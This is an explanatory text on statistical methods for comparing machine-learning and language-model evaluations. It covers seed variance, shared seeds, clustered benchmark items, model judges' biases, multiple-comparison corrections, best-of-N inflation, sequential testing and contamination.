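Reimers and Gurevych compared a training procedure with itself and found significant differences between single runs in 10.7% to 34.5% of comparisons, rather than the expected 5%. Errors that are independent across items cannot explain this excess. If each run gets item *i* right with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that only the first run is right is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and the probability that only the second is right is the same. Each item that only one run gets right is therefore equally likely to favour either run. If the items are also independent, the split is like a series of fair coin tosses, as McNemar's test assumes.

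The gap between two runs has a variance of 2 × sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *N*². When there is no real gap, a paired test estimates this variance as roughly the number of discordant items divided by *N*², which on average equals the actual variance. The false-positive rate should therefore stay near 5% however large the benchmark is.

The excess must come from positive covariances, which can arise because some runs really produce better models or because the items are related. A network that misses a company's name in one sentence of a news article will probably miss it in the next, so a test that treats the sentences as independent underestimates the role of luck. This is less of a problem for CIFAR-10, whose photographs have little to do with one another.

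The development scores help distinguish these explanations, because a better network should do better on both the development and the test data. On the TempEval event task, real differences between networks would have to make up about a third of the variance in test scores to produce the 10.7% false-positive rate. Development and test scores would then be clearly correlated, but the correlation was −0.02, so related sentences are a more likely explanation. For names in German news, the correlation was 0.42, so at least some of the differences between runs were real.

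### Where some runs are really better

Jordan's result depends on training the model long enough and testing it on the kind of data it was trained on. The table adds results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases.

| Training | SD on the test set | Estimated SD in true accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
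| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on the same 3,668 examples. Most of the variation among BERT-base runs was luck on particular items, but some BERT-large runs failed badly and produced much worse models. Picking the best run on separate validation data is therefore worthwhile for BERT-large. For BERT-base, the top 15% of runs on the validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data.

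Fine-tuning a much larger language model can also go wrong in this way. In the Greek experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, one change of seed cut a model's accuracy on logic questions with the answer "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began answering "unknown" instead. Independent errors would not change so many related answers in the same direction. Other traits hardly depended on the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

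Jordan also tested the 1,000 ImageNet models on images unlike their training photographs. The standard deviation in true accuracy rose from 0.034 points to about 0.18 on two of these collections and 0.26 on a collection of sketches, but only to 0.07 on the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. Models that are equally good at a familiar task can thus differ on an unfamiliar one. This limits how far the CIFAR-10 result applies to language models, whose benchmarks often look quite different from their training text.

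**Language-model pretraining.** If training runs make errors independently, the standard deviation of their scores cannot exceed the ordinary standard error of a single score. Summary figures are enough to check this. For the ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained, the standard deviation on HellaSwag was within this limit. On MMLU, it was 0.57 points and the standard error was only 0.37, so the errors could not all have been independent.

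Question format seems to matter. When Madaan and colleagues scored the models on the text of each MMLU answer instead of its letter, the standard deviation across runs fell to 0.22 points, below the standard error of 0.40. The models scored close to chance on the lettered version, so a slight bias toward one letter could have changed many answers at once. If so, the differences in score between runs had little to do with knowledge.

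van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent from run to run, although agreement on individual answers was only moderate, as one would expect if errors were largely independent. Two of the largest models were exceptions. Their training loss had suddenly spiked, and their accuracy fell outside the range of the other runs. A researcher who had trained only one of those two would have badly misjudged the procedure.

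*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 10% of their training data. Scores on a commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%, but the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Because the runs shared the first 90% of training, their spread understates how much separate runs would vary.

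**Reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so early luck can affect what it learns from later. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs for each of two training objectives, one rewarding accuracy and the other faithful reasoning. It measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning:

| Objective | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
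| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

Every effect was statistically significant within its own run, yet one has the opposite sign. Luck on single items is unlikely to explain this, so the models probably do behave differently. The gap between the two averages is only about one standard error if each run counts as one observation.

A related result, from *Phantom Gains* (2026), is suggestive but not conclusive. A model trained on its own majority answers learned to solve 20 of 175 problems and lost the ability to solve 11 others, a net gain of 9. With a second seed it gained 19 and lost 29, a net loss of 10, and with a third it gained 18 and lost 24, a net loss of 6. If errors were independent, the 19-problem difference between the first two seeds would be at least two standard deviations. But it is the largest of three possible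 comparisons, which makes a difference of that size more likely to arise by chance.

Other experiments with reinforcement learning show less variation or cannot separate its sources. Two runs in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark but one, where they differed by 4.0. *DyJR* (2026) compares four methods with three runs each and reports a lead of 1.5 points over the closer of two rivals, but does not present this as a significance test, because three runs reveal little about how much training varies. For agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes the variance between seeds as small, at 0.0025 to 0.0043 on average. Those are standard deviations of 5 to 7 percentage points, which would hide many real improvements.

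To measure the real variation, a researcher with several runs and their item-by-item marks can take the observed variance of the scores and subtract the variance expected if errors were independent. If *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) averaged 0.040 in the running example, luck on single items would produce a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The remaining variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which could come from real differences between the models or from related items.

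### Using the same seeds for both procedures

A researcher who plans five runs of each procedure must decide whether to use ten different seeds or the same five for both. Sharing seeds is a form of common random numbers, a technique that *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces to work by Kahn and Marshall in 1953. An engineer comparing two checkout layouts in a simulated supermarket, for example, can send the same simulated customers through both. A busy hour then affects both layouts, so it has less effect on the difference between them.

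Let σ be the standard deviation of each procedure's scores, *n* the number of runs of each, and ρ the correlation between the two procedures' scores on the same seed. With different seeds, the variances of the two averages add up to 2σ²/*n*. With shared seeds, the difference within each pair has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², so

Var(mean difference) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*

This is the same calculation as for pairing items, with seeds in their place. For σ = 1.2 points and five runs of each procedure:

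| Correlation ρ | Standard error | Runs of each procedure needed without pairing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 0.93 points | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0.76 points | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 points | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 points | 50 |

Shared seeds are worse than separate ones when the two systems' scores are negatively correlated under shared seeds. *Luck Is Not Skill* also gives a counterexample to the general claim that common random numbers reduce variance when a language-model agent learns from groups of attempts.

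Sharing a random draw helps most when the draw affects both alternatives similarly. In *FlowCred*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write prompts for a video generator. They give the generator the same four seeds for each of four candidate prompts, so that a prompt doesn't get credit for a lucky seed.

### A simulated economy

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested shared seeds in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement. The government sets taxes and spending in both versions of the economy, and in one it can also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs under each of three government objectives.

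The correlation between the two versions was between 0.92 and 0.99 for economic output and between 0.68 and 0.96 for wealth inequality. Sharma then calculated confidence intervals from the same runs, once as pairs and once as if they were unrelated. When the government's objective combined output and equality, the results were:

| Effect of the basic income | Estimate | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
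|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wealth inequality (Gini) | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality (Gini) | −0.022 | −0.044 to 0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (100,000s) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The fall in wealth inequality is clear with pairing, but the same data are consistent with a rise when the pairing is ignored.

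Sharma's explanation is that the simulated economy tends to settle into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one. Adding a basic income changes the outcome a little but leaves the economy in the same regime. In support of this, typical differences in output between the two versions on the same seed were less than 15% of the variation between seeds. But the two versions were otherwise nearly identical, and Sharma studied only one simulator and one policy change, so the correlations could be much lower for two unrelated training methods.

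### When a shared seed shares almost nothing

Two runs with the same seed may have nothing random in common, because each program uses the seed's random numbers differently. If two networks have different architectures, the same number may set a weight in the first layer of one and the third layer of the other. The second network may also use more numbers for its initial weights, so the program shuffles the training data into a different order.

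A researcher can avoid part of this problem by using separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order. Jordan's program does this, so it could train two architectures on the examples in the same order. But in 4,000 runs of 64 epochs, changing only the initial weights still produced a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when everything varied.

A tiny change at the start of training can make two networks with the same architecture differ almost as much as a change of seed would. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed but multiplied one weight in one of them by 1.001 at the start. After 128 epochs, they disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with completely different seeds. Two training procedures usually differ by much more than one weight, so sharing seeds between them would probably achieve little. *Impacts of floating-point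 non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that rounding differences alone made 1,000 small networks trained on one machine impossible to reproduce.

The two disputes are connected because the benefit of sharing seeds depends on why scores vary. If they vary because of independent errors that arise unpredictably during training, two runs with the same seed have little shared variation to cancel. Pairing works when something the two runs share affects many of their answers, such as the tax regime in Sharma's economy.

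Procedures that start from the same partly trained checkpoint should have more in common than procedures that share only a seed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes reliably sent training in a different direction during an early "chaotic" phase, but that this effect shrank rapidly as training continued.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, paired runs in this way. They trained 25 BERT models with different seeds and measured how closely each model's associations between occupations and gender correlated with real employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. They then trained each model further on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped. The new correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps the old range, but comparing each model with its own earlier version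 showed an average fall of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. These models had no matching checkpoints, so the researchers assumed a correlation of zero. They consider this safe because there is little reason to expect a negative correlation, and a positive one would only make their estimate of the standard error too large.

Both comparisons used the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples the training seeds as well as the test items. Each resample uses the same seeds for both procedures in a paired comparison, but draws seeds separately for each procedure in an unpaired one. The new models were less biased than the further-trained ones by 0.064, with a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the seeds lowered the p-value to 0.005, and resampling only the items lowered it to 0.053, so allowing for just one source of variation would have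 made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

### Checking whether pairing helped

The simplest way to check whether sharing seeds helps is to calculate the correlation between the two procedures' scores across seeds. Equivalently, sharing seeds has not helped if the differences within pairs vary as much as differences between unrelated runs would (1.7 points in the running example).

A few runs give only a rough estimate of the correlation between paired scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the ordinary models scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the models with the extra training scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points more. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.92, but three unrelated pairs of normally distributed scores would have a correlation at least that high about one time in eight. With five seeds, an estimated correlation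 of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.96.

Pairing also has a small drawback that the variance formula leaves out. A t-test on five differences estimates the spread from less data than a test on ten separate scores, so its threshold is 2.78 standard errors instead of 2.31. In the running example, the paired interval would extend about 2.1 points either side at a correlation of 0 and 1.5 points at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 1.75 for the unpaired interval. With five seeds, pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3. With Sharma's 22 seeds, the drawback is negligible.

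The researcher should choose the analysis before looking at the results. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value would produce too many false positives.

### Reusing one lucky seed

Pairing requires several seeds chosen without regard to their scores. A researcher who runs both procedures once with seed 42 gets only one difference in scores and can't tell how much it would change with another seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* found no seed among five that was consistently better across tasks, although some researchers believe that 42 is an especially good choice.

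Choosing a seed for its score causes a worse problem. If a developer trains B 50 times and reports the best score on the 500 items, that score will be about 2.7 points above B's average. This choice alone could produce almost the whole gap between A and B, even if the two procedures were equally good. Jordan's experiment suggests that little of this advantage would carry over to new items if the errors are independent.

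Running A with B's winning seed does not make the comparison fair, because that seed was lucky for B. If the two systems' scores on shared seeds have a correlation of 0.5, A would gain only about 1.3 points on average from that seed, and with zero correlation it would gain nothing. A developer who wants the best model may reasonably train several and choose one using separate validation data, and Jordan's results support doing this for BERT-large. But to compare the training procedures, the developer still needs the scores from all the seeds.

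## Related items, fallible graders and many comparisons

A paired test on 500 items assumes that the items are independent, that the grading is accurate, and that someone chose the two systems before seeing any scores. Public leaderboards often break these assumptions, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Kotawala audited two leaderboards and concluded that many of their rankings go beyond what the data support. In other cases, correcting for the broken assumptions changes almost nothing.

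### Several questions about one passage

Reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage, and multilingual tests repeat one question in several languages. A system that misreads a passage may get every question on it wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five questions about five passages. Statisticians call a group of related items like this a cluster.

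Miller gives a standard error for the gap that allows for clusters. If *D*ᵢ is the paired difference on item *i* and *D̄* is the gap, then

SE(gap) = (1/*n*) × √(sum over clusters of [sum of (*D*ᵢ − *D̄*) within the cluster]²)

The formula sums the deviations within each cluster, then squares each sum. Suppose a passage has two discordant items, and ignore *D̄*, which is small. If B wins both, they contribute (1 + 1)² = 4, whereas the ordinary formula would count 1² + 1² = 2. If each system wins one, they contribute 0. The clustered standard error is therefore larger than the ordinary one when the same system tends to win throughout a passage.

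If every cluster has *m* items and any two items in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In the running example, suppose the 500 items are five questions on each of 100 passages:

| Correlation of paired differences within a passage | Design effect | Standard error of the gap | Equivalent number of unrelated items |
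|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.73 points | 500 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.04 points | 357 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.44 points | 250 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.86 points | 100 |

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers safety prompts that developers write from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

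Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the ordinary one. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger.

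Those figures are for one system's score, so they include the difficulty common to both systems, which pairing cancels. Clustering still affects the gap when some passages suit one system better than the other. An analyst should estimate its effect from the paired differences rather than multiply a paired standard error by three.

Correcting for related items sometimes makes little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that accounting for repeated prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, because few prompts there occur more than once.

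The bootstrap can also handle clusters if it resamples whole clusters, as the software package *evalci* (2026) does. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own random effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this model agrees with Miller's formula if all items within a cluster are equally correlated. A disagreement between the two suggests that some items are more strongly correlated than others.

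All these methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and that some benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. Writing more questions about the same few sources doesn't solve this.

### When the grader is a model

An essay or a conversation has no answer key, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and then had the same five models grade all the answers from 1 to 10. Two of the contestants received these average scores:

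| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | 0.19 |

Gemini was a much more lenient judge than Qwen and gave both systems about 1.8 points more. The lead hardly changed, because leniency raises both scores equally and pairing cancels it. Pairing can't cancel a judge's preference for one of the two systems, however. GPT-5.2 rated its own answers above Gemini's, while the other four judges rated Gemini's higher. Qwen's small model tied for first place in its own ratings, although every other judge ranked it last.

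Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives how these errors affect a gap. Each score has a part due to the system, a part due to the item and a part due to the judge, plus parts for their combinations. If the same judges grade both systems on the same items, everything that doesn't involve the system cancels. For *n* items and *J* judges, this leaves

Var(gap) = 2 × [σ²(system × item)/*n* + σ²(system × judge)/*J* + σ²(rest)/(*nJ*)]

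The middle term is the judges' liking for particular systems. It doesn't contain *n*, so more items can't reduce it.

Suppose that a judge had marked the 500 items in the running example, and that judges differ in how much they favour B over A, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The usual standard error leaves this out:

| Items | Usual standard error | True standard error, one judge | True standard error, three judges | Usual 95% intervals that contain the true gap, one judge |
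|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 1.73 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 1.60 | 1.02 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 0.88 | 18% |

With more items, the usual interval narrows around the gap as measured by this judge. That interval is correct if the claim is only that this judge prefers B. But most readers want to know whether another competent judge would agree, which the interval doesn't measure.

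In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones on the safety benchmark AILuminate and a political rating task. On AILuminate, where three judges graded 141 responses, terms involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance. Using data from Chatbot Arena, Messing also compared 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt with the average verdict of three judges and five prompts. The intervals performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches only 78% of them contained that average.

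These results are about a single score, so they overstate the problem for a paired gap. The largest component on AILuminate, at 44%, was the difference in overall severity between judges, which pairing would cancel. The analysis also leaves out the judges' preferences for particular systems, which pairing can't cancel.

Anand measured those preferences using 350,000 judgments from nine judges, covering up to 59 systems. On MT-Bench questions with one judge, a gap had to reach 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale to be significant with 30 items, and 0.54 with 80. Even with unlimited items, the threshold would be about 0.47. The 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand found in published papers had a median of 0.17 points, and all were below 0.54.

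The thresholds depend on which judges are included and on the grading instructions. Anand's nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and current judges agreed with one another more. In a matched comparison, the threshold at 30 items fell from 0.61 to 0.56 with MT-Bench's own instructions and reference answers.

Anand also compared pairs of answer sets from the same system, found significant differences in only 2.5% of cases, and concluded that false positives are not the problem. But this check can't reveal false positives caused by a judge's preference for one system, because the judge would favour both of that system's answer sets equally.

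Asking judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, made them agree much more closely about which systems were better. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. In the published win rates that Anand collected, the median improvement was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always shows the new system's answer first could produce a typical improvement from order alone. Showing every pair in both orders removes the average effect of order.

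The main way to reduce the remaining grader error is to use several judges. On AILuminate, Messing projected that three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Zhu and colleagues avoid most of that cost by rotating the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the answers. With five gradings per question, a single judge's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of trials, compared with 20% under rotation. Neither method removes a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so using five models from one developer helps less than using five from different developers.

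A harness can cause the same problem as a judge, because an evaluator usually uses the same one for every task. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line. The published error bars include only variation between attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing allowed for some harnesses suiting some models better than others, the error bars overlapped for every pair.

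### Twenty systems and 190 comparisons

Twenty systems make 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. If all twenty are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level will produce 9.5 false positives on average. These tend to cluster, because one lucky system may beat several others. If all pairs of systems are equally correlated, the chance of at least one false positive is about 92%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.05/190, or 0.00026. Holm's correction gives the same protection but finds more real differences:

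1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all the later ones are not significant.

With three comparisons and p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three are significant. The Bonferroni correction would use 0.017 for all three, and only the first would be significant.

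To see why Holm's correction works, suppose that *k* of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least *k* comparisons remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* has a p-value that low is at most *k* × 0.05/*k*, or 5%. The comparisons don't have to be independent, which matters because every system answers the same items.

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the gap needed for significance. With 500 items, 75 of them discordant, a gap has to be about 3.4 points to be significant on its own, but about 6.2 points to be the first of 190 comparisons to pass.

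The correction must count every comparison that somebody could have reported. A developer who tests a model against 19 rivals and mentions only the most favourable result has made 19 comparisons. *evalci* therefore applies Holm's correction to all pairs, even if the user shows only some of them. A customer who narrowed the choice to A and B before seeing any scores has made only one comparison.

### The best of ten

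The best score among several variants tends to be inflated, even after p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good variants of a system, such as different prompts or settings, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best variant will beat the average of the ten by about 1.85 points (1.54 × 1.2) on average. That is more than half the gap between A and B. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 because the variants answered the same items, the advantage would be 1.31 points. Choosing the random seed with the highest score inflates the result in the same way.

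Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain by doing this with 27 equally good variants. On Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, a 56-point lead means winning about 58% of matches.

| Who decides the matches | Gain with about 163 matches per model | Gain with 3,464 matches per model |
|---|---:|---:|
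| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One model judge, one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Three model judges, five prompts | 32 points | 7 points |

More votes remove most of the advantage when people decide, but a developer can still exploit the preferences of a single judge.

The same thing happens on a leaderboard even if every developer submits only one system, because the system in first place was probably lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems had attempted the same 500 tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random with replacement and measured how much higher each draw's winner scored on those tasks than on all 500. After scaling the average excess to the full benchmark, they concluded that the 79.2% scores of the two systems tied for first were about 0.9 points too high.

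The method was tested by repeatedly splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half. The winner on one half scored on average 2.4 points higher there than on the other half, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated amount that luck added to the leaders' scores in early 2026. This suggests that a typical rise was no larger than the luck in a record score. The seven records could still be real improvements, because the previous records were also partly luck and more systems were competing in early 2026 than in 2025.

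### An audit of two leaderboards

Kotawala asked whether leaderboards have enough items to support the gaps they display. The measure is a resolution ratio:

*q* = items in the benchmark / items needed to detect a gap of the observed size

The denominator comes from the usual formula for a paired test with 80% power at the 5% level. A gap counts as resolved if *q* is at least 1. In the running example, the benchmark has 500 items and would need about 1,300, so *q* is 0.38.

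This is a stricter standard than p < 0.05, because it requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors (a p-value of about 0.005) instead of 1.96. A gap that is only just significant at the 0.05 level has a *q* of (1.96/2.80)², or 0.49. An example is the gap between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, which had a p-value close to 0.05.

Kotawala compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which makes 40 pairwise comparisons. The 11 unresolved comparisons included all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved.

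The other benchmark, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten were unresolved. One of these pairs, the models ranked eighth and ninth, had a p-value of 0.008, which would be significant in an ordinary test. The audit therefore counts some pairs as unresolved even though there is fairly good evidence of a difference.

Kotawala repeated the audit with stricter methods:

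| Method | Open LLM Leaderboard, unresolved | MMLU-Pro, unresolved |
|---|---:|---:|
| One planned test per pair | 11 of 40 | 4 of 9 |
| Holm or Bonferroni correction | 14 of 40 | 4 of 9 |
| Allowing for repeated looks | 14 of 40 | 5 of 9 |
| Treating subjects as clusters | – | 6 of 9 |

For the 6.6-point gap between fourth and fifth place, clustering raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. Questions within a subject had a correlation of only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, this gave a design effect of 31.5. The gap was still 2.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.009. Accounting for clustering also raised the p-value for the gap between fifth and sixth place from 0.00005 to about 0.12.

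Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on the claim. If the claim is only about which model is better in these 14 subjects, the subjects are fixed and differences between them aren't chance. A claim about academic subjects in general needs the correction, because the 14 are then a small sample. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity test, and it does change with the definition of a cluster. Grouping the questions at random left 4 pairs unresolved, splitting each subject in two left 5, and grouping by difficulty left all 9.

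### Power calculated from an observed gap

Kotawala's ratio resembles a practice that Hoenig and Heisey criticised in 2001. Researchers with a non-significant result often calculate the power their test would have had if the true effect equalled the observed one. This "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. A p-value of 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, and a larger p-value gives less. Explaining a non-significant result by low observed power is therefore circular.

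Kotawala uses *q* to show how large a benchmark would have to be to reliably detect the gap between two models, not to argue that the models are equal or different. Kotawala accepts that *q* for a single pair contains no more information than the p-value.

A small observed gap is a poor basis for estimating how many items a benchmark needs. On one task, two models split 241 discordant items 121 to 120, and the formula gives a requirement of 2.4 million items. A few different answers would have changed this figure enormously. Even if a benchmark has exactly the right number of items for the true gap, the observed gap will fall below the true one by chance about half the time, making *q* less than 1.

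A benchmark designer can avoid the difficulty by deciding beforehand what gap would matter, say 2 points, and calculating how many items are needed to detect it. Kotawala also tested the formula for this purpose on three pairs of models. Random samples of the recommended size detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time, close to the intended 80%.

### Looking again as results arrive

An evaluator who checks the scores during a test and stops when the gap becomes significant is more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. If A and B are equally good and the evaluator checks after every 100 of the 500 items, at least one of the five checks will be significant at the 5% level about 14% of the time.

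Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 items and compared them 200 times along the way. They used Holm's correction, which accounts for the number of pairs but not for repeated checks. At least one check produced a false claim of a difference in 30% of runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with a normal approximation. With a single planned check, both rates were below 4%.

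Their remedy treats evidence as winnings in a betting game. To test whether B is better than A, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fixed fraction λ of the current total on B for each item:

new total = old total × (1 + λ*D*)

If λ is 0.25, the total grows by a quarter when only B is right, shrinks by a quarter when only A is right, and otherwise stays the same. If B is not really better, the total can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every item and declare B better if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of error. Since nobody knows the best λ beforehand, Khosravi and Huo average the totals for five values. In the running example, 45 wins and 30 losses give a final average of about 2.3, well short of 20.

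To compare several models, the method eliminates possible rankings as evidence against them accumulates and reports only what the remaining rankings have in common. In the simulation with six equal models, it made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

Being able to look at the results at any time usually reduces a test's power somewhat. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that a similar method needed about 2.15 times as many items as a single planned test. But it can also save work, because an evaluator may stop testing a model as soon as its position is clear. On MMLU, Khosravi and Huo needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine which of 395 models were in the top three.

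Their method assumes that the list of models is fixed at the start, but most leaderboards keep adding more. A twenty-first model raises the number of pairwise comparisons from 190 to 210. This lowers the thresholds in Holm's correction, so a difference between two older models can stop being significant even though neither score has changed.

### Errors that repeat every time

All these corrections are for noise, which would change if somebody repeated the evaluation with new items, judges or answers. They don't remove bias, which pushes the gap in the same direction every time. One source of bias is contamination, where benchmark items leak into a system's training data. Suppose 50 of the 500 items had leaked into B's, and B solved all 50 but would otherwise have solved 35. The leak would then explain the whole 15-item gap. With ten times as many items and the same share leaked, the gap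 would still be 3 points, but the p-value would fall from 0.105 to less than one in ten million.

Unequal prompts can have a much larger effect. Messing tried five wordings of the instructions for MMLU. With four of them, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. If one system had received that prompt and the other had received one of the first four, the gap would have been highly significant but would not have reflected a difference in ability.

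Equal budgets can still be unfair. In Anand's experiment, about 15% of the answers were cut off at the length limit, which lowered the scores of wordy systems with every judge, so more judges would only have confirmed the result. Budgets can also be unequal, since a developer may give its own system more attempts, more time or better tools than it gives a rival's.

An evaluator can look for bias by changing the suspected cause and measuring the gap again, for example by giving both systems the same prompt and a higher length limit. An evaluator who suspects contamination can write new items of the same kind after both systems have finished training, then use a significance test to check whether B's lead is smaller on the new items than on the old ones.
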